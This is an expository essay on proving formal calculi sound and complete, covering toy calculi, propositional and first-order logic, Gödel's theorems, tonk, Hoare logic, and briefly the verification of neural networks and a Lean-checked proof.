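# Proving a formal calculus correct for its intended meanings, and how far such proofs reach into machine learning

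## What a correctness proof for a formal calculus claims

A formal calculus is a language of symbol strings with some starting strings, the axioms, and rules for deriving new strings from old ones. The rules depend only on the shape of the strings, so a person or a machine can apply them without knowing what the symbols stand for. Systems of logic are formal calculi, as are the rule sets computer scientists use to reason about programs and the languages of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. People build calculi to learn about other things, such as numbers or programs. A correctness proof is a mathematical argument that the strings the rules derive are true.

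A toy calculus for addition has all the parts. Its strings have the form x+y=z or x+y≠z, where x, y and z stand for blocks of one or more strokes.

- Axiom: `I+I=II`
- Rule 1: from x+y=z, derive the string with one more stroke in x and one more in z.
- Rule 2: from x+y=z, derive the string with one more stroke in y and one more in z.
- Rule 3: from x+y=z, derive x+y≠w, where w is any block longer or shorter than z.

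A derivation is a finite list of strings, each of which is an axiom or follows from an earlier string by a rule:

1. `I+I=II` (axiom)
2. `II+I=III` (from line 1 by Rule 1)
3. `II+II=IIII` (from line 2 by Rule 2)

These lines don't depend on reading the strokes as numbers. That reading comes from a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what the strings denote and when they are true. Here a block of n strokes denotes the number n. The string x+y=z is true when the numbers for x and y add up to the number for z, and x+y≠z is true when they don't. So line 3 is true because two plus two equals four. Its derivation plays no part in making it true, so a proof is needed to show that derivability and truth agree.

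### Soundness, completeness and consistency

A calculus is sound if everything it derives is true under the formal semantics, and complete if it derives everything that is true under the formal semantics. It is consistent if it never derives both a string and its denial, which in the toy calculus means both x+y=z and x+y≠z for the same blocks. The definition of consistency refers only to strings and needs no semantics.

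The toy calculus has all three properties. Its axiom is true and its rules derive only true strings from true strings, so by induction on the length of the derivation, everything it derives is true. It is complete because we can construct a derivation of every true string. For example, applying Rule 1 four times and Rule 2 twice to the axiom gives 5+3=8. Rule 3 then gives the true inequalities. Small changes to the calculus can leave it with some of these properties but not others.

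| Calculus | Sound | Complete | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | yes | yes | yes |
| Without Rule 2 | yes | no: `II+II=IIII` has no derivation | yes |
| With `I+I=III` as the axiom instead | no | no: `I+I=II` has no derivation | yes |
| With an extra rule, "derive any string at all" | no | yes | no |

The calculus with the wrong axiom derives only false equations, because each sum comes out one too large, but it never derives a contradiction. A consistency proof alone is therefore weak evidence that a calculus is right about its subject. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a sound calculus derives only true strings. The semantics never makes a string and its denial both true, so a sound calculus must also be consistent.

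Logics need a slightly richer semantics because their strings can be about different subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the standard semantics for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there is". An interpretation consists of a non-empty set of objects, called the domain, and an assignment that gives each name an object and each predicate letter the objects (or pairs, or triples) it is true of. An argument is valid when no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. A logic is sound if only valid arguments have derivations, and complete if all valid arguments have them.

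A calculus whose sentences have many interpretations can be complete and consistent but still unsound. An example is a sound and complete calculus for first-order logic with a single sentence letter, P, added as an axiom. The enlarged calculus is complete because every valid argument keeps its derivation. It is also consistent, because some interpretations make P true, and everything derivable from P is true in those as well. But P is false in other interpretations, so the calculus derives a sentence that is not a truth of logic.

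### From Frege to Tarski

In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege, in *Begriffsschrift*, set out a logic whose derivations depend only on the form of the expressions, but he did not ask whether it was complete or consistent. An axiom he later added to derive much of mathematics from logic proved inconsistent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*. David Hilbert treated completeness and consistency as mathematical questions. The notes to his Göttingen lectures of 1917–18 contain proofs that propositional logic, the part of logic without "for all" and "there is", is consistent and also complete, in the sense that adding any underivable formula as an axiom produces a contradiction. Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays made the modern question possible by separating the calculus from its interpretation. According to Zach (1999), in *Completeness Before Post*,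 Bernays's 1918 thesis presented the calculus first and its interpretation afterwards, then connected them with a theorem: "Every provable formula is a valid formula and conversely." Bernays thought so little of the completeness half that he omitted its proof when he published the work in 1926, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Emergence of First-Order Logic*. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the completeness problem for first-order logic in 1928, and Kurt Gödel solved it in 1929 by proving that every valid argument of first-order logic has a derivation. In 1931 his incompleteness theorem showed that no consistent calculus with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic derives every truth about the natural numbers. This is compatible with the completeness theorem, which concerns truth in all interpretations rather than in the natural numbers alone.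 Alfred Tarski gave a mathematical definition of truth in 1933, and he and Robert Vaught revised it in 1956 into the version logicians use today.

### Four things that have to match

Anyone who uses a calculus in practice relies on four things: the intended meaning, which is the subject matter the designers had in mind before anyone formalised it; the formal semantics; the rules; and the software that applies the rules. A soundness proof covers only the connection between the rules and the formal semantics.

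A correctness proof for a formal calculus claims that its rules match its semantics. Both are mathematical objects, so the match can be a theorem. The proof does need a metatheory, the background mathematics used to reason about the calculus, and the metatheory has assumptions of its own. Tarski concluded that a truth definition for a language has to be given in an essentially stronger language, so a soundness proof for a rich calculus that uses such a definition assumes more than the calculus does. Logicians also don't all accept the same metatheory. The Lindenbaum lemma, a standard step towards completeness, assumes at each stage that a set of sentences either is consistent or isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intuitionists reject the lemma for this reason, since they do not accept that every statement is either true or false.

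That the software follows the rules can also be proved, because a program is a formal object too once its programming language has a semantics. The theorem is that the program accepts a derivation only if the rules permit it. This needs a separate proof, because the soundness proof covers only the rules. Suppose a checker for the toy calculus stores the length of each block in one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. The checker records a block of 257 strokes as having length 1, so it accepts "257+1=2" as the axiom. The user gets a false result even though the calculus is sound.

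Checking that the semantics matches the intended meaning is a different kind of task from proving soundness. Suppose the designers of the toy calculus meant it to describe hours on a twelve-hour clock. The rules derive that eleven plus two is not one. This is true under the formal semantics, and the soundness theorem still holds, but it is false for clocks. No theorem of the same kind could have caught the mistake, because what the designers had in mind is not a mathematical object until somebody formalises it. Even then, somebody would have to check whether the new formalisation matches the designers' intention.

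Tarski's work partly closes this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains his requirement, which he called Convention T. A good definition of truth must let one prove, for every sentence of the language, that the sentence is true if and only if its counterpart in the metalanguage (the language the definition is written in) holds. For the toy calculus, one would have to prove, among other things, that `I+I=II` is true if and only if one plus one equals two. This check catches mistakes, but it assumes that the reader already understands the right-hand side and agrees that it is the intended meaning. Someone thinking of clocks would have intended a different one.

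Logic has the same difficulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a deductive system is correct only if its rules correspond to intuitively valid principles of inference, and classical, relevance, intuitionistic and free logicians disagree about which principles those are. Philosophers also disagree about how closely a formal language should match a natural one. Some hold that formulas display the underlying form of ordinary sentences. Others treat a formal language as a model of a natural one, much as a collection of point masses is a model of physical bodies, so they expect some mismatch.

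A recent case had people checking several of these matches in a hurry. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of number theory, as 17 million lines in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
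- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the vetted statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means nobody had added the conclusion as an extra assumption.

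Agreement among separately written checkers is good evidence that no single program's bug caused a false step to be accepted, but it is no evidence that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement had been subtly wrong, every checker would still have accepted the proof, and only the experts who read the statement could have caught the error. It helped that the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which had taken it from work unrelated to Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib the year before.

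### Specifications and neural networks

For a program, the thing to prove is usually a specification: a formal statement of a property that the program should have. A specification for a sorting program might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in increasing order. A proof can connect the program to the specification. Whether the specification captures what people wanted is again a matter of intended meaning. (Leave out "the same items", and a program that always returns an empty list meets it.)

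A neural network is a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer's outputs are the network's answer, such as a score for each possible label for the photograph.

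A network with one input and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of a number x, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Here somebody chose the weights, 1 and −1, for a reason. In practice nobody does. A training program starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a collection of examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to shrink the error. Suppose that training on examples of absolute values ended at

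1.01 × ReLU(x) + 0.98 × ReLU(−x).

We can prove that this network's output is nonnegative for every input, and that it is within 0.1 of the right answer for every x from −5 to 10. The 0.1 bound fails at x = 20, where the output is 20.2, but testing only inputs between −5 and 5 would not reveal this.

With two units anyone can do this by hand. Large networks have billions of weights, and people want to use them where a wrong answer could do serious harm, which is a reason to want the kind of guarantee that a soundness proof gives for a calculus. The arithmetic inside a network is as mechanical as the rules for strokes. But the designers of a calculus pick each rule because it preserves truth, whereas nobody picked the network's weights. Nobody has a formal statement of the right answer for a task like recognising a cat in a photograph, either.

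## How to prove that the rules preserve truth

The toy calculus for addition is sound because its axiom is true and its rules lead only from truths to truths. Soundness proofs for real logics check each axiom and each rule in the same way. Most of the cases are short. The hard part is stating exactly what each rule must preserve, which is easy to get wrong, as the rule for "for all" shows.

### A soundness proof for propositional logic

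Propositional logic has sentence letters p, q, r and so on, the symbol ¬ for "not" and the symbol → for "if … then". "Or" and "and" need no symbols of their own: A∨B can abbreviate ¬A→B, and A∧B can abbreviate ¬(A→¬B). A valuation gives every sentence letter one of two values, T for true or F for false. The truth tables then fix the value of every longer sentence:

| A | B | ¬A | A→B |
|---|---|---|---|
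| T | T | F | T |
| T | F | F | F |
| F | T | T | T |
| F | F | T | T |

A→B is false only when A is true and B is false. A tautology is a sentence that is true under every valuation, and soundness here means that every derivable sentence is a tautology.

The lecture notes *Propositional Logic* use three axiom schemes, a simplification of Frege's 1879 system due to Jan Łukasiewicz and John von Neumann:

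- A1: A→(B→A)
- A2: (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C))
- A3: (¬A→¬B)→(B→A)

Each scheme stands for infinitely many axioms, one for every choice of sentences A, B and C. The only rule is modus ponens: from A and A→B, derive B. Derivations in this calculus are laborious. Even p→p takes five lines:

1. p→((p→p)→p) (A1)
2. (p→((p→p)→p))→((p→(p→p))→(p→p)) (A2)
3. (p→(p→p))→(p→p) (from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens)
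4. p→(p→p) (A1)
5. p→p (from lines 4 and 3 by modus ponens)

The soundness proof begins with the axioms. Four rows are enough for A1 and A3:

| A | B | B→A | A1: A→(B→A) | ¬A→¬B | A3: (¬A→¬B)→(B→A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | T | T | T | T |
| F | T | F | T | F | T |
| F | F | T | T | T | T |

A truth table for A2 would need eight rows, so it is quicker to suppose that A2 is false and derive a contradiction. If A2 is false, then A→(B→C) is true and (A→B)→(A→C) is false. This second formula is false only if A→B is true and A→C is false. Since A→C is false, A is true and C is false, and since A→B is true, B is true as well. But then B→C is false, so A→(B→C) is false, which contradicts our supposition. So A2 is never false. These checks cover every instance of the schemes, however long, because only the truth values of A, B and C matter.

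Modus ponens preserves truth because A and A→B are both true only in the first row of the truth table, and B is true in that row.

Fix any valuation and take any derivation. Suppose that all the lines before line k are true under the valuation. If line k is an axiom, as the first line must be, it is true by the checks on A1–A3. If it comes from two earlier lines by modus ponens, those lines are true, so line k is true too. By induction every line is true, including the last. Since the valuation was arbitrary, the last line is a tautology.

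The proof extends to derivations from premises if we take any valuation that makes the premises true and add a third case, in which line k is a premise. The conclusion is then true whenever the premises are. Adding a rule to the calculus likewise adds one case to check and leaves the others unchanged.

### A rule that breaks the proof

Suppose somebody adds a reversed version of modus ponens that derives A from A→B and B. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent ("If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained"). The induction fails for this rule because in the third row of the truth table, where A is false and B is true, both premises are true but the conclusion is false.

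A failed case doesn't by itself show that the calculus derives anything false. Take the silly rule "from the letter p, derive the letter q". It also fails to preserve truth, under any valuation with p true and q false. But if the derivation has no premises the rule never gets used, because p is not a tautology and so never appears as a line. To show that the reversed rule does real damage, we need a derivation. Let X be any axiom and Q any sentence at all:

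1. X→(Q→X) (A1)
2. (Q→X)→(X→(Q→X)) (A1)
3. Q→X (from lines 2 and 1 by the reversed rule)
4. X (axiom)
5. Q (from lines 3 and 4 by the reversed rule)

So the enlarged calculus derives every sentence, and it does so without using modus ponens.

### Introducing "for all"

First-order logic adds names, predicates such as F and R, variables, and the symbol ∀ for "for all". The formula ∃xA, "there is an x such that A", abbreviates ¬∀x¬A. An interpretation, also called a model, gives meanings to the names and predicates but not to the variables. The x in Fx is free, meaning that no quantifier (∀x or ∃x) governs it, so Fx has no truth value until x is given an object to stand for. An assignment gives each variable such an object. ∀xA is true under an assignment if A is true under every assignment that differs from it at most in the object for x. The definition varies the assignment instead of checking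 A for every name because a domain can contain objects without names, as the universe contains unnamed stars.

The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* keep A1–A3 and modus ponens and add principles for ∀, slightly simplified from a calculus that Hilbert and Ackermann presented in 1928. The notes reason with arbitrary names. With free variables in that role, the additions are:

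- A4: ∀xA→A(t), where A(t) is A with t in place of every free x. Here t is a name or a variable, and no quantifier inside A may govern t in its new place.
- A5: ∀x(A→B)→(A→∀xB), provided that x is not free in A.
- Generalisation: from A, derive ∀xA, provided that x is not free in any premise.

We must show that if an interpretation and an assignment make all the premises true, they make every line of the derivation true. The cases for A1–A3 and modus ponens carry over unchanged. For A4, if A is true whatever x stands for, it is true when x stands for the object that t denotes. For A5, suppose that ∀x(A→B) and A are both true. Because x is not free in A, A stays true whatever x stands for. A→B is also true whatever x stands for, so B is too, and therefore ∀xB is true.

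The case for generalisation uses the rule's condition that x is not free in the premises. Suppose A is an earlier line, and take any assignment that makes the premises true. By the condition, the premises stay true if we assign x any other object in the domain. By the induction hypothesis, A is true under the changed assignment too. So A is true whatever x stands for, which makes ∀xA true.

The induction hypothesis has to cover all assignments at once, because the case for generalisation needs A to be true under many of them. In the propositional proof, one could instead fix a single valuation at the start.

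Without its condition, generalisation can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. Suppose the domain contains just the numbers 1 and 2, and F means "is even". If x stands for 2, the premise Fx is true. Generalisation then gives ∀xFx, "everything is even", which is false because 1 is odd.

The same mistake can lead from a true sentence without free variables to a false one. In the calculus of the Technical University of Munich's *FOL Proof Theory*, each line has the form Γ ⇒ Δ, which means that if all the formulas on the left are true, at least one on the right is. Its rule for introducing ∀ replaces Fy on the right with ∀xFx, provided that y is not free in the new line. Its rule for introducing ∃ on the left has the same condition. Someone who ignores the condition on the ∀ rule can write:

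1. Fy ⇒ Fy
2. Fy ⇒ ∀xFx (∀ rule, although y is still free on the left)
3. ∃xFx ⇒ ∀xFx (∃ rule, with its condition met)

On the domain of 1 and 2, this leads from the truth "something is even" to the falsehood "everything is even".

The condition in A4 prevents a similar problem. Without it, ∀x∃yRxy→∃yRyy would be an axiom. This formula is false when R means "differs from", because each of the two numbers differs from the other but neither differs from itself.

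When a derivation has no premises, the condition on generalisation excludes nothing. The rule in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* then allows the step from Fa to ∀xFx for any name a. This is safe, though it looks outrageous, because Fa is never derivable from the axioms. Only sentences such as Fa→Fa are, and these hold of every object. The rule therefore guarantees that if Fa is true in all interpretations, ∀xFx is too, but a single interpretation can make Fa true and ∀xFx false. Since a rule that is safe to apply to theorems can be unsafe to apply to assumptions, anyone who writes a soundness proof has to decide whether a rule should preserve truth in all interpretations or in each one.

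### Tonk

So far the truth tables came first and the rules had to live up to them. Some philosophers prefer the opposite order, and hold that the rules for using a logical word give it its meaning. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior tested that idea by inventing a connective called "tonk", with two rules:

- From A, derive A tonk B.
- From A tonk B, derive B.

The first rule resembles a rule for "or", and the second resembles a rule for "and". Together they let us derive any sentence from any other. For example, from "two is even" we can derive "two is even tonk the moon is cheese", and then "the moon is cheese".

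To make both rules sound, a truth table for tonk would have to make A tonk B true whenever A is true, as the first rule requires, and false whenever B is false, as the second requires.

| A | B | First rule requires | Second rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | nothing |
| T | F | T | F |
| F | T | nothing | nothing |
| F | F | nothing | F |

The second row would have to contain both values, so no table works. Woleński (2024), in *Tonk, Syntax, Semantics, Pragmatics*, draws the same conclusion for the standard truth tables, and takes it as evidence that logic rests on semantic and pragmatic assumptions as well as on rules. The usual rules for "and" let one derive A∧B from A and B together, and either part from A∧B. By contrast with the previous case, exactly one table satisfies these rules, with T in the first row and F in the others.

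*Talking with Tonkers* argues against the consensus that tonk refuted the view that any collection of rules can fix a meaning. According to *Connectives stranger than tonk* (2006), tonk trivialises any logic in which derivability is transitive, and Roy Cook has given tonk a semantics by modifying one with four truth values. In a logic without transitivity, one can go from A to A tonk B, and from A tonk B to B, but one can't chain the two steps to get from A to B. Giving up transitivity is a large sacrifice, since a derivation written as a list of lines depends on chaining steps. For somebody designing an ordinary calculus, tonk is a reason to write down the semantics before trusting the rules, however natural each rule looks alone.

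### What soundness and completeness are good for

Since soundness implies consistency, the two soundness proofs show that propositional and first-order logic are consistent. They also provide a way to prove that a sentence can't be derived from given premises. There are infinitely many derivations, so checking them one by one could never establish this, but a single interpretation can. For example, if the domain contains only 1 and 2, F is true only of 1, and G is true only of 2, then "everything is F or G" is true but "everything is F or everything is G" is false. By soundness, the second sentence can't be derived from the first.

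The same method can show that A3 doesn't follow from A1 and A2, using a semantics other than the intended one. If we keep the usual table for → but make ¬A true whatever A is, A1 and A2 are still true in every row because they don't contain ¬, and modus ponens still preserves truth. Everything derivable from A1 and A2 is therefore true in every row. But when A is false and B is true, A3 is false, because its left side (¬A→¬B) is true and its right side (B→A) is false. So A3 can't be derived from A1 and A2. The example also shows that a calculus can be sound for a semantics that has nothing to do with its intended meaning.

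Soundness doesn't guarantee that a calculus has enough rules. A calculus with no axioms, for example, is sound. Completeness means that every valid argument has a derivation, so anyone who hasn't found one yet can keep looking, knowing that it exists. In propositional logic completeness is unsurprising, because the truth table for a sentence with n letters has only 2ⁿ rows to check. First-order interpretations, however, can have domains of any size, finite or infinite. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls it "astonishing" that a mechanical method finds every sentence true in all these interpretations.

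Gödel's 1930 proof builds a countermodel whenever there is no derivation. He first reduced the problem to formulas of a standard shape, such as ∀x∃yA(x,y). For such a formula, he considered a growing series of conditions without quantifiers: A(0,1), then A(0,1) and A(1,2), then A(0,1) and A(1,2) and A(2,3), and so on. If some stage is contradictory, a finite truth table is enough to show this, and the calculus can refute the original formula. If no stage is contradictory, each stage has at least one valuation that satisfies it, and only finitely many. One can then choose an endless sequence of valuations, each extending the last, which describes an interpretation on the natural numbers in which the formula is true.

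Most textbooks now use a method that Leon Henkin published in 1949. To show that an underivable sentence A is false in some interpretation, it goes as follows:

1. Start from the premises together with ¬A. This set is consistent, because otherwise A would have a derivation.
2. Add new names, so that for every sentence "there is an F" some name c comes with a sentence of the form "if there is an F, c is one".
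3. Go through all the sentences of the language in turn. Add each one if the set stays consistent, and otherwise add its negation.
4. Build an interpretation out of the names themselves. Each name denotes itself, and F is true of c exactly when the sentence Fc is in the set. (If the set contains c=d, the two names have to share one object.)
5. Show by induction on the length of sentences that a sentence is true in this interpretation exactly when it is in the set.

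Since ¬A is in the set, A is false in the interpretation while all the premises are true. Intuitionists object to step 3, which is the Lindenbaum lemma. Georg Kreisel later used the completeness theorem to argue that the formal definition of validity matches the informal one. Second-order logic, which can also quantify over properties, has sound calculi, but none is complete for its standard semantics.

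The situation is much worse for truth about one particular subject than for truth in all interpretations. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is first-order logic plus the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. Gödel noticed that the strings of PA can be coded as numbers, so statements about derivations become statements of arithmetic. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* codes the string 0=0 as 2¹×3⁵×5¹, which is 2,430.

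This coding let Gödel construct a sentence G that is true exactly when G has no derivation in PA. The same trick works in English. A phrase's "doubling" is the phrase preceded by itself in quotation marks. The sentence "'has an underivable doubling' has an underivable doubling" is then about itself. If PA derives only truths, it can't derive G, because G would then be false. So G is true, and PA can't derive its negation either, because the negation is false.

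This is the simplest form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and it assumes that PA is sound. The general form assumes only consistency and applies even to very weak systems of arithmetic. The toy calculus for addition is exempt because it is not expressive enough to describe its own derivations. Presburger arithmetic, which is PA without multiplication, is also exempt and has a complete set of axioms.

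Gödel's two theorems together show that PA has unintended interpretations. PA doesn't derive G, so by the completeness theorem there is an interpretation in which all of PA's axioms are true and G is false. G is true of the natural numbers, so this interpretation must be about something else. No list of first-order axioms can rule out every unintended interpretation, even if it includes every true sentence of arithmetic. To see why, add to those sentences a new name c and the axioms c≠0, c≠1, c≠2 and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and those are all true if c names a large enough number. So the whole collection is consistent, and by completeness it has an interpretation, in which c names an object that can't be reached by counting up from 0.

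### Using logic to justify logic

The soundness proof for modus ponens is awkward because its last step is modus ponens itself, in English. Written out in full, the argument is: A and A→B are true; if A and A→B are true, then B is true; so B is true. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that justifying deduction runs into problems analogous to those of justifying induction, where people defend relying on past experience by saying that it has worked so far.

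Her test case is the reversed rule, which she calls "modus morons". Its defender can start by supposing that A→B and B are true. By the truth table, if A is true then, given that A→B is true, B is true. B is true, so A is true. The last step uses the reversed rule, just as the argument for modus ponens uses modus ponens. If an argument for modus ponens may rely on the rule it is trying to justify, it is hard to see why an argument for modus morons may not.

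Michael Dummett had suggested an answer in a 1973 lecture, also called "The Justification of Deduction". He distinguished arguments meant to persuade someone who doubts the conclusion, which fail if they are circular, from arguments meant to explain something the audience already accepts. On this view, the soundness proof explains to people who use modus ponens why it works, so it doesn't need to persuade a doubter. That seems right but incomplete, because a user of modus morons could also claim to be explaining something.

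The five-line derivation with the reversed rule, modus morons, gives a reason to treat the two rules differently. Modus morons and A1 together yield every sentence, while modus ponens and A1 do not. People who reason with modus morons and A1 could therefore "prove" that any rule is sound, so their proof that modus morons is sound is no evidence that it is. People who reason with modus ponens can try to prove modus morons sound, but they will fail at the third row of the table. Because such attempts can fail, a successful proof by their method is some evidence that a rule is sound. A defender of modus morons could still drop A1 or accept that every sentence is derivable.

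*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) responds to Haack by making justification relative to a cognitive end. It treats logical norms as hypothetical, meaning that a logic is valid in so far as it serves some such end, so one has to state the end before asking whether the logic is justified. For a soundness proof, the end is never to go from truths to a falsehood. Intuitionists can use a different standard. *Mayberry on justification of logic*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes an approach that goes back to Dag Prawitz. One shows, without using interpretations, that the rules preserve possession of a "canonical warrant", roughly a proof in a standard direct form. The posting also raises the question of whether one could prove that no system of rules can be shown sound without using those same rules.

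How much the circularity matters depends on what is in doubt. The proof in this section won't convince an intuitionist who rejects A3, because the truth tables assume that every sentence is true or false. But most people who write soundness proofs already trust the logic they use in them. They want to know whether they made a mistake in designing a new rule, such as leaving out a condition on a variable, and the proof finds such mistakes.

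### Why the metatheory has to be stronger

A second limit concerns how much mathematics a soundness proof assumes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For PA, the argument uses the sentence G. If PA derived G, it could also verify that derivation by calculation, and so derive "G is derivable", which amounts to the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't derive G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA derives Con→G, where Con is the arithmetical sentence for "PA is consistent". If PA also derived Con, it would derive G by modus ponens. So a consistent PA doesn't derive Con.

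Soundness implies consistency, so PA can't prove its own soundness either. Its language can't even express that soundness in full. Suppose PA had a formula True such that, for every sentence A, it derived "True(A) if and only if A". The method that produced G would also produce a sentence L for which PA derives "L if and only if not True(L)". From these two equivalences, PA would derive "L if and only if not L", which is a contradiction. This is a version of Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language cannot define its own truth. Arithmetic can define derivability, however, because a machine can check derivations and arithmetic can describe what machines do.

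The claim that PA derives only true sentences can be expressed without the word "true", by stating "if A is derivable, then A" separately for each sentence A. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that PA can derive this statement only for sentences A that it derives anyway. Suppose that PA derives "if A is derivable, then A" but doesn't derive A. Then PA with ¬A as an extra axiom is consistent, and this enlarged calculus derives "A is not derivable in PA". That sentence is equivalent to the enlarged calculus's own consistency, which, by Gödel's theorem, it can't derive.

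A stronger metatheory can do all of this. We can add to PA a predicate "true", with axioms such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are", and allow the predicate in proofs by induction. The extended theory can then prove that the axioms of PA are true and the rules preserve truth, so everything PA derives is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* calls this conclusion the Global Reflection Principle and describes it as the most natural and full expression of a system's soundness. It also explains that the principle need not be assumed separately, because natural theories of truth for PA already prove it. But as the philosopher Heck points out, PA with a theory of truth proves that PA is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it is stronger than PA. Proving this extended theory sound requires a still stronger one.

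*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows this regress for ZFC, the axioms of set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject. Anyone convinced that ZFC is sound can add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on without end. None of this would reassure a sceptic about ZFC, who has even less reason to trust the stronger theories. A proof in ZFC of its own consistency wouldn't have helped the sceptic either, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. The real loss for mathematicians was Hilbert's hope of proving strong theories consistent from weak and uncontroversial ones.

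For many calculi, the proof needs only modest assumptions. PA can prove that pure first-order logic is consistent, for instance, because "for all" makes no difference on a domain with a single object, so truth tables are enough. The designers of a calculus built for a narrow purpose can prove it sound without assuming anything that mathematicians don't already assume, because ordinary mathematics is far stronger than the calculus. A calculus meant to hold all of mathematics requires stronger assumptions. The soundness proof for the language of Lean, for example, uses a model in set theory with axioms beyond ZFC.

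## How to prove that rules for reasoning about programs are correct

The sentences of first-order logic are about objects that stay the same, but a program changes the values of its variables as it runs. A calculus for programs therefore needs strings that describe the variables before and after the program runs. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced such strings, which people now write as {P} S {Q}. S is a program, and P and Q are assertions, which are formulas about the values of the variables. The string means that if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true when S finishes. For example, {x=4} x := x+1 {x=5} is true because the instruction adds 1 to x.

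Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that Alan Turing proposed attaching assertions to programs in 1949, twenty years before Hoare's rules, so that a checker could go through them one at a time. Robert Floyd turned this idea into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967. Hoare's rules apply to program text instead, so a proof can follow the structure of the program.

### The rules and their soundness

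Hoare's calculus has one axiom scheme and three kinds of rule:

- Assignment: {P(t)} x := t {P(x)}, where P(t) is P(x) with t in place of x.
- Sequence: from {P} S {R} and {R} T {Q}, derive {P} S; T {Q}.
- Loop: from {P∧B} S {P}, derive {P} while B do S {P∧¬B}.
- Consequence: from {P′} S {Q′}, derive {P} S {Q}, provided that P→P′ and Q′→Q are true.

The assignment axiom works backwards from the postcondition. For x=5 to be true after x := x+1, the precondition is found by replacing x with x+1 in x=5, which gives x+1=5, or x=4. A forward version, {true} x := t {x=t}, is unsound, though it looks more natural, because for x := x+1 it would give x=x+1, which is false.

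In the semantics, a state assigns a whole number to each variable. A program denotes the relation that holds between states σ and τ when running the program from σ ends in τ.

- x := t relates σ to the state in which x has the value that t had in σ and everything else is as before.
- S; T relates σ to τ if S relates σ to some state ρ and T relates ρ to τ.
- while B do S relates σ to τ if a finite chain of states leads from σ to τ, where S relates each state to the next, B is true in every state before the last, and B is false in the last. (If B is false at the start, the chain is just σ.)

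The Hoare triple {P} S {Q} is true if Q is true in state τ whenever P is true in state σ and S relates σ to τ. According to Apt and Olderog, the first soundness proof for Hoare's calculus, in 1974, also treated programs as relations.

As with logic, the proof goes through the rules one by one. After an assignment x := t, x has the value that t had before, so P(x) is true afterwards exactly when P(t) was true before. For a sequence, if P is true in the starting state σ, then R is true in the intermediate state ρ, and so Q is true in the final state τ. The consequence rule only adds a true implication at each end.

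For the loop rule, suppose that {P∧B} S {P} is true, and take any chain of states for the loop that starts with P true. By the definition of the loop, B is true in every state before the last and false in the last. So if P is true in any state before the last, it is also true in the next state, by our supposition. By induction, P is true in the last state, where B is false, as the conclusion requires. An assertion that the loop body preserves in this way is called a loop invariant.

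The assignment case of the proof relies on the fact that, in this semantics, changing x leaves every other variable unchanged. Many real languages don't guarantee this. In a language with pointers, two names can refer to the same memory cell. The axiom gives {y=0} x := 1 {y=0}, which is false if x and y share a cell. Hoare listed pointers among the features that "present real difficulty".

### Adding the numbers from 1 to n

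This program adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
s := 0; i := 0;
while i < n do (i := i+1; s := s+i)
```

We want to show that if n≥0 at the start, then 2s=n(n+1) at the end. We need to check the invariant "2s=i(i+1) and i≤n" at three points.

1. Before the loop, both s and i are 0, so the invariant reduces to 0=0 and 0≤n, which follows from n≥0.
2. For the loop body, work backwards from the invariant. Putting s+i for s and then i+1 for i gives "2(s+i+1)=(i+1)(i+2) and i+1≤n". This follows from the invariant and i<n, because 2s+2(i+1) = i(i+1)+2(i+1) = (i+1)(i+2).
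3. After the loop, i<n is false and i≤n is true. So i=n, and the invariant becomes 2s=n(n+1).

For n=4 the states at the top of the loop are:

| i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The result is 10, as it should be, and the proof covers every other n as well.

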